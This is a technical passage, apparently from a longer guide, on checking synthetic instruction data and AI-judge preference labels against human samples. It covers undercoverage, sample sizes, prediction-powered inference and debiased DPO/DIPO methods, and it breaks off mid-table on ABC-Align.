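Categories reveal gaps only at the level of detail someone chose. Zhao and colleagues describe a check that doesn't need categories. They fine-tuned a language model on the prompts in one dataset and measured the probability it assigned to the prompts in another, reasoning that the first dataset covers the second if training on the first prepares the model to predict the second. A developer could fine-tune a model on the generated prompts and read the few hundred real requests to which it assigns the lowest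 probability. Some would contain typing errors or pasted documents, but requests about topics missing from the generated prompts should also be among them.

Diversity scores can't replace these comparisons. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), vocabulary diversity scores ranged from 58 to 87 for collections with human prompts and from 53 to 77 for synthetic ones, so a score in the sixties could come from either. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes about 1.08 billion instructions built from 4.3 million templates, with no template accounting for more than 0.09% of the instructions. That rules out heavy repetition, but a dataset can still be spread evenly over the wrong requests. According to the study's fitted formula, ten times as many source documents yield only about 1.7 times as many templates in use.

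### Why reweighting can't restore a missing request

Survey statisticians call this problem undercoverage. It arises when the list they sample from omits part of the population or gives it too small a chance of selection. Weisstein points out in *Undercoverage* that a larger sample from the same list doesn't help.

Weighting can compensate for a topic that appears too rarely in generated prompts, but it can't restore one that is absent. For example, a health service might receive three kinds of request, and a model might generate prompts of each kind in different proportions. The weight for each kind is its share of real requests divided by its share of generated prompts.

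| Kind of request | Real share | Generated share | Weight | People who prefer the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine symptoms | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 55% |
| Medicines | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 66% |
| Emergencies, such as an overdose | 5% | 0% | None possible | 100% |

People prefer caution 60% of the time over the real requests, but 56.1% of the time over the generated ones, even if people label every pair. Weighting can raise the second figure only to 57.9%, because it corrects the balance between the first two rows but the third row has no generated requests to weight.

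Chen, Li and Wu (2024), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, give the formula for the remaining error. If $W_1$ is the share of the population with no chance of selection, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the averages for the covered and missing parts, then

$$\text{bias} = W_1(\mu_0-\mu_1) = 0.05 \times (0.579 - 1.00) \approx -0.021$$

A model trained on this data gets no examples of emergencies, though two points may seem tolerable. Neither the overall share nor its margin of error would show that they are missing.

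Weighting depends on positivity, which means that no distinctive kind of unit is systematically missing from the sample. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) describes a very unbalanced sample that still met this condition. A survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US election was 93% male, and only 1% of its 345,000 respondents were 65 or older, but that 1% was still about 3,400 people. After statistical adjustment, the survey came closer to the national vote than a leading average of polls did.

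Chen and colleagues distinguish undercoverage that arises by chance from undercoverage caused by a fixed feature of the process. If a generator produces an overdose prompt once in 50,000 attempts, a developer can eventually collect enough of them by running it longer, but more runs won't help if it refuses to write such prompts. The few repeats in Yin and colleagues' persona data came from the model refusing to write a prompt for certain personas. A developer should therefore record refusals before a duplicate filter deletes them.

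When undercoverage has a fixed cause, one can fit a model to the covered part of the population and extend it to the missing part. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the model also holds for the missing part. In the health example, this means assuming that preferences about routine symptoms predict preferences about overdoses. They describe a safer option, which is to measure the missing part directly with a follow-up sample. For instruction data, this requires collecting real emergency messages or having people with relevant experience write them.

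Real examples can also guide the generator. In *CASTLE* (2026), a study of search queries, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between synthetic and real queries was 12.91 when the generator had no examples, 1.01 when it had queries from a survey, and 0.75 when it had real queries. (This measure is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.) Alternatively, the developer can keep the real prompts and generate only the answers. In *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) used more than 50 open-weight models to answer prompts from WildChat, so the prompts have only the gaps that WildChat has.

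### Would people endorse the answers?

A realistic prompt can still have an answer that most people would reject. Recent measures of quality in instruction data mostly don't check for this. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by simple scores and tested which scores predicted better training results. The best predictor was the share of each example taken up by the answer rather than the prompt. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds examples about moral values to an existing instruction dataset but does not audit the values already in it.

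Human review of a sample is more direct, but what it shows depends on what the reviewers have to decide. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow a given user's values. The researchers took 24 statements from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, and matched each with a prompt from PRISM. GPT-4o wrote two answers with opposite stances for each prompt, and the researchers then had the answers rewritten in different styles, such as warm or cold.

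Three in-house annotators, two at PhD level and one at master's level, rated 200 of these answers from −2 to +2 on four criteria. A rating of at least 1 counted as acceptable.

| Criterion | What the annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Value fidelity | Whether the answer represents the intended value | 84.4% |
| Style adherence | Whether it has the intended style | 98.8% |
| Comparative quality | How it compares with others for the same value and style | 98.8% |
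| Appropriateness | Whether it is a sensible reply to the prompt | 100% |

Annotators gave acceptable ratings 98.6% of the time, which is good evidence that they thought GPT-4o usually wrote what the researchers had asked for. The agreement figures add little, because annotators who pass nearly everything will mostly agree by chance. Most of the disagreement was about value fidelity. If all the failing ratings were for value fidelity, 94.4% of the ratings on that criterion would have been passes, and three people who passed answers at random at that rate would all agree 84% of the time. So the annotators may have disagreed about which answers failed, even though they agreed that most were fine.

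An answer can also earn full marks for value fidelity even when the annotator disagrees with it. For the statement "God is not important in my life", the answer only has to express that view clearly. That suits a benchmark that needs answers on both sides, but a developer choosing answers for an assistant to imitate has to ask whether people would want the assistant to say them.

Three colleagues can't settle that for a wider public. If a quarter of the public would object to an answer, three people chosen at random would all accept it 42% of the time. In-house annotators aren't chosen at random, either. They have similar educations, work in the same place, and may know what the answers were supposed to express. A religious reader might find that an answer meant to represent traditional belief describes it as an outsider would. Having the same three people rate 2,000 answers instead of 200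 would not reveal such objections.

A review for endorsement would therefore need several people from each relevant group to judge every sampled answer. Mixing in human-written answers, without telling reviewers which are which, would also help. If reviewers accept 80% of the generated answers, the developer needs to know whether they accept 95% or 75% of the human-written ones.

### When one model does everything

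In Yin and colleagues' pipeline, the model being trained generates its own prompts, answers and labels, so the same error can affect every stage. For example, a model that treats a dangerous dose as safe may write an answer recommending it, then label that answer as better because it is clear and direct.

The evaluation included some human material, namely questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and difficult user queries in one of the chat benchmarks. But AI judges scored all the chat benchmarks. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to a set of reference answers 66.0% of the time, up from 38.1% before training. To check that the gain didn't depend on one judge, the researchers repeated the test with three other language models, which also found large gains. Several judges can still share a preference,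 as the studies of correlated errors showed.

Yin and colleagues did not have people rate the answers or relabel any of the pairs, which makes one of their experiments hard to interpret. They had different judges label the generated answers, trained a model on each set of labels, and used another language model, Qwen2-72B, to compare each trained model's answers with the reference answers. Training on Gemma's own labels gave a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4o's. Yin and colleagues attribute the result to Gemma's strong ability as a judge, but it could also mean that Gemma and Qwen2-72B favor similar kinds of answers. Human labels on a random sample of the same pairs would have shown which judge was closer to people's choices.

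## How many human judgments does a check need?

A few hundred human judgments can reveal a large error across a whole dataset, but checking several groups or a rare topic can take thousands. The number needed depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A larger sample can't make up for choosing the wrong records or the wrong people.

### Sample sizes

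If people judge a simple random sample of $n$ records, the 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ is $E = 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Rearranging gives the sample the developer needs:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

In the running example, people and the AI judge disagreed on 25% of 500 pairs, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 800 pairs (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.03²).

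| What the developer estimates | Margin | Pairs needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 5 points | 290 |
| Disagreement rate | 3 points | 800 |
| Disagreement rate | 1.5 points | 3,200 |
| Gap between the human and AI shares for caution | 3 points | 1,030 |
| Difference in disagreement rate between two groups | 3 points | 3,200 |
| Disagreement rate in each of eight groups | 3 points | 6,400 |

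Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Estimating the rate separately for eight topics takes eight times as many pairs as one overall estimate with the same margin, because judgments about medicines don't help estimate the rate for emergencies.

The right margin depends on the largest error the developer decided in advance to accept. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that researchers who fix a target in advance also know when to stop rewriting the prompt. Without a target, they may keep adjusting the prompt until it fits the validation sample by luck.

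### Choosing the records

These sample sizes assume that the developer draws records at random from the full list, so that each has a known chance of selection. The first 500 pairs in a file, or pairs that looked odd to a reviewer, could differ from the rest in ways that no formula can correct.

The chances needn't be equal. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 pairs concern emergencies such as an overdose. A simple random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 10 of them. If people and the AI judge agreed on all 10, a true disagreement rate as high as 26% would still be plausible. The developer can instead sample the two kinds of pair separately:

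| | Emergencies | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 500 | 49,500 |
| Pairs that people judge | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of selection | 40% | 1.6% |
| Weight (1 divided by that chance) | 2.5 | 61.9 |
| Disagreements | 100 | 198 |

The raw disagreement rate of 29.8% is too high because emergencies make up a fifth of the sample but only a hundredth of the dataset. Weighting each disagreement by the number of dataset items it represents gives (100 × 2.5 + 198 × 61.9) / 50,000, or 25%. Sampling extra emergencies reduces their margin of error from about 31 points to 7 or less, while the margin for the whole dataset rises only from 2.7 points to 3.0.

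If the aim is a precise overall figure, more human labels should go to the parts of the data where the judge's errors vary most. Mozer (2026) recommends this rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. If a pilot study found that the judge disagreed with people on 2% of pairs about one topic and 25% about another of the same size, the second topic should get about three times as many labels.

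Active learning, a common way to choose training examples, also favours difficult records. A model selects the records it classifies with the least confidence, people label them, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving or the budget runs out. This can train a classifier efficiently, but those records will usually have a higher disagreement rate than the whole dataset. To use them in a validation sample, the developer would have to give every record some chance of selection and log that chance.

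### Several raters per pair

With a fixed budget, asking more people about each pair means covering fewer pairs. Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair, as in one of the two explanations of the running example, and the developer can pay for 1,500 judgments. The developer can estimate the overall share of judgments favoring caution to within 2.5 points by collecting one judgment on each of 1,500 pairs, or to within 3.0 points by collecting three on each of 500 pairs.

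Collecting one judgment per pair is therefore better for estimating the overall share, but it can't show whether people disagree about the same pair. A second judgment on 100 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to distinguish the two explanations. If people are unanimous, all 100 second judgments will match the first, but if they split 75–25 on each pair, only about 62 will. Measuring the split on particular kinds of pair takes many more second judgments.

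The number of raters matters as well as the number of judgments. One rater may favour caution more than another on every pair, so judgments from the same person partly repeat each other. The formula for correlated AI judges also applies here. If judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, 500 judgments are worth about 145 independent ones when they come from 10 people and about 417 when they come from 100.

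### Who judges, and how the developer asks

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling is much like answering a survey, so developers can use what survey researchers know about errors in people's answers. One source of error is who takes part. If people who accept labelling work have different preferences from the service's users, a larger sample of them gives a more precise estimate of the labellers' preferences but doesn't correct for the difference.

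*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, reports that crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, with lower incomes. It also reproduces a Pew Research Center comparison in which seven online survey samples differed from 20 benchmark figures by an average of 5.8 to 8.1 points. A 3-point margin of error does not account for this bias.

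Weighting can correct an imbalance in characteristics the developer has recorded. Suppose half of a service's users are younger, and 80% of younger users and 40% of older users prefer caution. If 400 of 500 raters are younger and each gives one judgment, the unweighted share preferring caution is 72%. Giving older raters four times the weight of younger ones corrects this to 60%, but the estimate is then only as precise as one from about 340 judgments in a balanced sample. Weighting also works only if the older people who do labelling work have the same preferences as older users in general.

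The wording and layout of the task can matter just as much. The course describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets using five versions of a task. Across the versions, they marked 52% to 59% of the tweets as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech. These 7-point ranges are almost as large as the 9-point gap between the human and AI shares in the running example. So a developer who words the question differently for people and for the AI judge could mistake an effect of wording for a difference in judgment.

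Eckman and colleagues describe several other effects that a developer can test for or avoid:

- People flagged fewer tweets as a session went on. Showing the pairs in a different random order to each rater prevents this from affecting the same pairs every time.
- When half of the raters in one experiment had a "don't know" option, fewer than 3% used it and the overall results didn't change. The option lets people admit that they can't choose, apparently without encouraging them to skip the work.
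- Survey respondents often ignore definitions behind a link, so anything a rater needs to know belongs in the question itself.
- Raters who see a suggested label may trust it too much and leave errors uncorrected.

The last effect is especially dangerous in a validation sample, because it makes the AI judge look more accurate than it is. One time-saving method that Fang and colleagues list is to have a strong language model draft the reference labels for people to verify. For preference labels, it is safer to hide the AI judge's choice until the rater has answered. A small pilot that records how long people spend on each pair can also reveal confusing instructions and careless raters before the main sample begins.

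### Keeping the sample separate

Fang and colleagues say that the human-labelled records must stay out of the judge's prompt examples and training data. Otherwise the judge will do better on those records than on the rest. Suppose the developer puts some of the 500 validation pairs into the prompt, and the gap between the human and AI shares falls from 9 points to 3 on the sample but stays at 9 elsewhere. Subtracting 3 points from an AI share of 70% would give an estimate of 67%, when people prefer caution in about 61% of pairs.

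If there are too few human labels to set some aside for the final check, the developer can split them into two parts, adjust the judge on one, measure its errors on the other, then swap the two and average the results.

### Combining human and AI labels

Once people have judged a random sample, the developer can use it to correct the AI labels on all the other pairs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the average AI label and adds the average error measured in the sample:

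$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar f_N + (\bar y_n - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the share of the $N$ pairs without human labels in which the AI judge chooses caution, and $\bar y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the human and AI shares on the $n$ pairs with both labels. If the AI judge chooses caution in 70% of the 49,500 remaining pairs, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.69) = 0.61. The estimate is unbiased if the sample is random, no matter how poor the judge is.

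An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The variance of the PPI estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

With 49,500 AI labels the second term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the variance of the difference between human and AI labels. The difference is 1 on 8% of pairs, −1 on 17% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.25 − 0.09² = 0.242. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240, so the AI labels add no precision.

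The tuned form, PPI++, fixes this by giving the AI labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar y_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI labels. In the running example, the covariance is 0.52 − 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.106 and the variance of the AI labels is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, so $\lambda$ is about 0.49.

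People chose caution on 75% of the pairs where the AI judge did and on 26% of the others, a difference of 49 percentage points. The judge chose caution one percentage point more often on the remaining pairs than in the sample, so people would probably have chosen it about half a point more often there. Plain PPI overcorrects by adding the full point. When $N$ is large, plain PPI improves on using the human labels alone only if the best weight for this adjustment is above one half.

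| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.600 | 0.557 to 0.643 | 500 |
| Plain PPI | 0.610 | 0.567 to 0.653 | 490 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.605 | 0.567 to 0.643 | 640 |

Mozer shows that survey statisticians had both formulas long before PPI. Plain PPI is the difference estimator, which Claes Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and PPI++ has the same form as the generalised regression estimator. Survey statisticians used census or administrative records to predict an answer for everyone in the population, then corrected the predictions with a sample of real answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same connection and notes that the survey work concentrated on averages and totals, while most papers on PPI also cover quantities such as regression coefficients. A developer could therefore use PPI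 to correct an estimate of how strongly length is rewarded, as well as an estimate of the share favouring caution.

Survey researchers also warn against using one correction for every group. Suppose people prefer caution in 75% of pairs about medicines and 45% of pairs about routine symptoms, the two topics are equally common, and the AI judge chooses caution in 69% of both. The average correction is −9 points, which gives 60% for each topic and hides the 30-point difference between them. Mozer proves that more human labels don't reduce this error. Calculating a separate correction for each group does, but it again requires enough human labels in each. Camuffo and colleagues similarly note that when models annotate data for research, even one with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors depend on the variables under study.

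Before relying on the correction, the developer should compare the AI labels inside and outside the sample. Here they favour caution in 69% of pairs inside the sample and 70% outside it, a difference that chance easily explains. A much larger difference would suggest that the sample wasn't random or that the judge had changed. Companies sometimes update their models without notice, so the developer should label all the pairs with the same version.

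### How many human labels the AI judge can save

Better use of the same labels can't reduce the uncertainty much further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study the case where both labels are yes or no and the people's sample is random. They prove that no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of labels can beat tuned PPI. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI labels, each human label is worth at most

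$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the judge, however many AI labels there are. In the running example $\rho$ is 0.47, so the limit is 1.28, which is how 500 labels become 640.

The next table shows how the limit changes with the judge's quality. It assumes that people and the judge both choose caution 60% of the time, so the judge has no overall bias.

| Disagreement with human labels | Correlation | What 500 human labels are worth, at most |
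|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.48 | 650 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 950 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 1,340 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 2,530 |

Improving the judge won't always get the developer to a lower row of this table. If people split 75–25 on every pair, even a judge that always picks the majority's answer will disagree with a quarter of the individual labels.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that AI labels will reduce the number of human judgments needed. Suppose people approve 90% of a model's answers, and an AI judge approves 90% of them at random. The judge will agree with people 82% of the time and its average will be exactly right, but its labels won't reduce the number of human judgments needed, because their correlation with the human judgments is zero.

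Dorner and colleagues also prove a simpler limit for a developer who wants to know how often a model succeeds. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, the judge can't save more than half of the human labels. Suppose a model fails on 10 answers in 100 and a judge makes 10 errors. Even if the judge catches every failure and errs only by rejecting good answers, half of its 20 rejections are wrong, and each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is only as informative as 1.8 human labels without them.

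This factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the running example, where the judge's 75% agreement is higher than the 60% share for caution. It matters most when a developer tests a new model with an older or equally capable judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many errors as the model, the limit rises to eight.

The savings factor was often well below two in the researchers' tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4 came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers consistently increased the savings, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These judges are now old, but the limit also applies to newer pairs of models because it depends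 on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

The remaining uncertainty shrinks only as people judge more records. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit when training includes an unbiased correction.

### When the human sample is very small

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ is guaranteed to improve on human labels alone only when the sample is large. Angelopoulos and colleagues had described it as always improving on them, because it can reduce the weight on a poor judge. But the developer has to estimate that weight from the same few human labels, and an error in the weight adds variance.

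For normally distributed data with unlimited AI labels, they find that PPI++ beats the human labels alone only if the correlation satisfies

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The correlation has to exceed 0.045 with 500 human labels and 0.24 with 20. These thresholds are approximate because preference labels aren't normally distributed. The running example's correlation of 0.47 is well above both, but a weaker judge could make the estimate for a small group worse.

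Small samples also make the usual intervals too narrow. The standard variance formula ignores the error in estimating the weight, so the calculated precision is always higher than with the human labels alone, even when the true precision is lower. Mani and colleagues tested this with AlphaFold, a protein structure model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled data alone.

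They recommend cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the human labels in half, estimates the weight from one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias from using the same labels twice, and it brought coverage back up to that of the labelled data alone. The drawback is a higher threshold, about 0.35 with 20 labels. For a handful of overdose pairs, collecting more human judgments is a better use of effort than refining the correction.

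### When earlier answers determine what people judge next

Some developers use previous answers to choose each new comparison. Chatbot ranking sites do this to focus on closely ranked models, but their rankings can still be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on one mathematics leaderboard had a statistical range of 1st to 29th place.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this situation. Its method, PP-Rank, corrects the AI judge's predictions with human comparisons and weights each comparison by one divided by its chance of being selected at the time. Without those weights, the models that people compared most often would have too much influence on the scores.

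They tested it on about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten language models. The dataset had no human comparisons, so they used a reward model to simulate human preferences. Each trial used 10,000 of these simulated preferences, plus AI judgments on 30,000 other prompts.

| Result | Simulated human labels only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that correctly certified the best model | 52% | 74% |
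| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of the confidence intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Trials that recovered the exact ranking | 28.6% | 35.7% |

Both columns use selection weights and adaptive sampling. With uniform sampling and no AI judge, only 38% of trials certified the best model. The 36% fall in mean squared error is equivalent to collecting about 55% more human comparisons.

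The weights were essential. When the sampling concentrated on the leading models, coverage of the 90% intervals for differences between two models never fell below 88% with PP-Rank, but fell as low as 0% with ordinary PPI++. A developer who sends pairs to people because the AI judge seems unsure about them faces the same problem, and can correct for it with weights only if they recorded each pair's chance of being selected.

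Sargent and colleagues also used the judge to query expensive models less often. In a separate simulation with four models, this cut costs by 53% when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities, by 14% when they were half true and half unrelated to people's preferences, and by almost nothing when they were entirely unrelated. Precision stayed about the same in each case. But they prove that if people's preferences vary at all and the chance of asking them about a given pair of models falls to zero, the estimate for that pair improves more slowly than usual as the data grows.

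## Can a small human sample correct training on AI labels?

A small random sample of human labels can remove an AI judge's average bias from training. But the correction adds noise, and with very few human labels the noise can do more harm than the bias. Prediction-powered inference corrects a single number, such as the share of people who prefer caution. Training a model involves fitting millions of parameters at once, so researchers have applied the same idea to the loss that training minimises.

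### Correcting the loss

Simply adding the human labels to the AI ones barely helps. In the running example, the AI labels favor caution in 70% of the 49,500 pairs without human labels, and the human labels favor it in 60% of the other 500. Pooling them gives 69.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the AI labels alone and 0.41 for the human ones.

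Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the judge's error instead. Their method, debiased DPO, calculates the DPO loss on the 500 human-labelled pairs twice, once with each set of labels. The difference estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and the developer subtracts it from the loss on the other pairs:

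$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z_i$ is the AI label and $z_i$ is the human one. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets of pairs come from the same source. If we treat every pair as the same choice, this loss is lowest at a share of 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61, which is also the plain PPI estimate and corresponds to a score gap of 0.45.

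The bracket is zero wherever the two labels agree, so the whole correction comes from the 125 pairs on which they differ. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use almost the same loss to train image generators, and they show how hard those pairs pull. They prove that the corrected loss equals an ordinary one in which each human-labelled pair has a new target:

$$\hat z_i + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z_i-\hat z_i)$$

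In the running example, 1 stands for caution, 0 stands for directness, and the multiplier is 100. If the person chose caution and the judge chose directness, the pair's target is 100 instead of 1. In the opposite case, the target is −99.

Pham and colleagues expect these amplified targets to also move the model's predictions on similar pairs, so 125 pairs could correct the other 49,500. But a large network could memorise the 125 pairs, and the loss would then keep falling as the score gaps on those pairs grew without limit. The proofs in both papers avoid this by assuming a model of limited complexity. In practice, a developer would have to stop training early or watch the loss on held-out human labels.

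### When the human labels come from another source

A developer may want to reuse an existing human dataset whose answers came from a different model. Xia and colleagues allow for this with the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ the one that wrote the human-labelled ones. This is a density ratio, like the one that Volker and colleagues use to compare datasets. It gives more influence to human-labelled pairs that resemble the rest of the training data.

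Such weights can become extreme with long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the other does, the weight for a pair of 100-token answers is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and a single pair could dominate the correction. The weights also don't adjust for differences in the prompts or in the people who judged the answers.

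It is safer to draw the human sample at random from the pairs the AI judge labels, so that every weight is 1. Pham and colleagues usually did this and found little gain from varying the weights between pairs.

### What limits the correction

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best achievable. With $v$ for the complexity of the model and $\nu$ for the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, the bound adds up three sources of error:

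- having a limited number of AI labels, which contributes in proportion to $\sqrt{v/N}$;
- having a limited number of human labels, which contributes in proportion to $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$;
- misestimating the weights, which contributes in proportion to $\sqrt{\nu}$ times the size of the mistake, and nothing if the weights are known.

The bound leaves out constants, but if they were equal, the shortage of human labels in the running example would add about five times as much to the bound as the shortage of AI labels. Halving the larger contribution would take four times as many human labels, or a judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often. Such a judge may not exist, because no judge can match every human label when people disagree with one another.

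### Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption

Debiased DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, when nearly everyone prefers the same answer, the fitted score gap can grow so large that the penalty for moving away from the starting model has little effect. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids scores. It maximises the probability that people prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's, minus the usual penalty.

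Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, is a debiased version of IPO. At each step, the model in training and the starting model both answer a set of prompts, and the AI judge estimates how often the model in training wins. DIPO then subtracts from this estimate the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, weighting each pair by how likely the two models are to produce its answers and capping extreme weights. These weights have to change as the model in training changes.

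This extra work yields a bound in which errors in the judge and errors in the weights are multiplied. If each were 10%, their joint contribution would be about 1%. Xia and colleagues also prove that DIPO estimates the win rate more precisely than the human labels could alone, and as precisely as any well-behaved method can. But the proof assumes that the judge's preference probabilities approach people's as the data grows, and a judge that always leans 9 points too far towards caution doesn't meet that condition.

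### Tests of debiased DPO and DIPO

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on datasets with trusted labels. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the original label on a random 20% of the records. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on all the original labels. In the table, temperature is the amount of randomness in how the model writes.

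| Task | Ordinary DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries, temperature 0.1 | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Summaries, temperature 1.0 | 45.50% | 63.88% | 62.09% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 58.99% | 68.72% | 68.52% |

For film reviews, the figures show how often a sentiment classifier rated the trained model's text as more positive than the starting model's. For the other tasks, they show how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. On film reviews, Debiased DPO closed 77% of the gap between ordinary DPO and DPO with all true labels, and on the other tasks it closed at least 90%. It beat training on all true labels in two rows, probably by chance, since it had strictly less information.

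These results are less informative about real AI judges than they look. Random flips at a rate below one half pull every preference towards an even split but don't reverse any. With 40% of labels flipped, a 90–10 preference becomes 58–42 and a 60–40 preference becomes 52–48. Random flipping could not turn a 60% preference for caution into 69%, as the judge in the running example does. *MemReward* (2026), which predicts rewards from a small number of labels, also tested random errors but not systematic bias. Its training stayed robust with up to half of the predicted rewards randomly flipped.

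Xia and colleagues also ran a dialogue test with more realistic errors. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, served as the AI judge, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, served as the human annotator. They agreed on 62.43% of pairs, about as often as the flipped and true labels had. At the lower temperature, ordinary DPO scored 72.26%, debiased DPO 79.08%, and DPO with all the larger model's labels 83.70%. Debiased DPO therefore closed 60% of the gap between the other two methods, and it closed 53% at the higher temperature. The correction helped noticeably less than it had with random flips.

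People supplied the trusted labels only for the summaries and dialogue in the table. GPT-4o mini supplied them for the film reviews. In DIPO's summary and dialogue tests, Qwen3-1.7B, the weak judge from the earlier experiment, usually stood in for the human annotator. People did not rate the trained models' answers in any of the tests.

Xia and colleagues also did not train a model on the 20% of true labels alone, so their experiment can't show whether the AI labels added anything. There is some reason to doubt that they did. If people choose each answer equally often and 40% of AI labels are flipped, plain PPI's estimate of how often people choose one answer has at least 60% more variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. Training a model is a different problem, but the correction in debiased DPO also gives the AI labels full weight.

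DIPO's results were mixed. On film reviews, it won 87.44% of comparisons, against 79.86% for ordinary IPO. But a simpler version of IPO, which trains on a fixed dataset and doesn't correct for bias, scored 86.84% on film reviews and beat DIPO in four of the six summary and dialogue results. On summaries at the lower temperature, for example, it scored 73.07% and DIPO scored 71.71%. A variant of DIPO that gives the human labels extra weight reached 77.55%, well below the 85.28% from training entirely on true labels.

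### Accepting some bias for less noise

Frankel and colleagues argue that insisting on an unbiased correction is a mistake when human labels are scarce. Their method, ABC-Align, works on the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model's parameters. It mixes three gradients:

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,g_{\text{AI, other pairs}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{AI, same pairs}}$$

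The last gradient uses AI labels on the pairs that people have also labelled. Familiar methods correspond to particular choices of $a$ and $b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Train on human labels only |
| 0 | 1 | Train on AI labels only |
| 1 | 1 | Correct in full, as in debiased DPO with equal weights |
| 1 | Adjusted during training | PP-SSL, an earlier method by Noa Shoham and colleagues |

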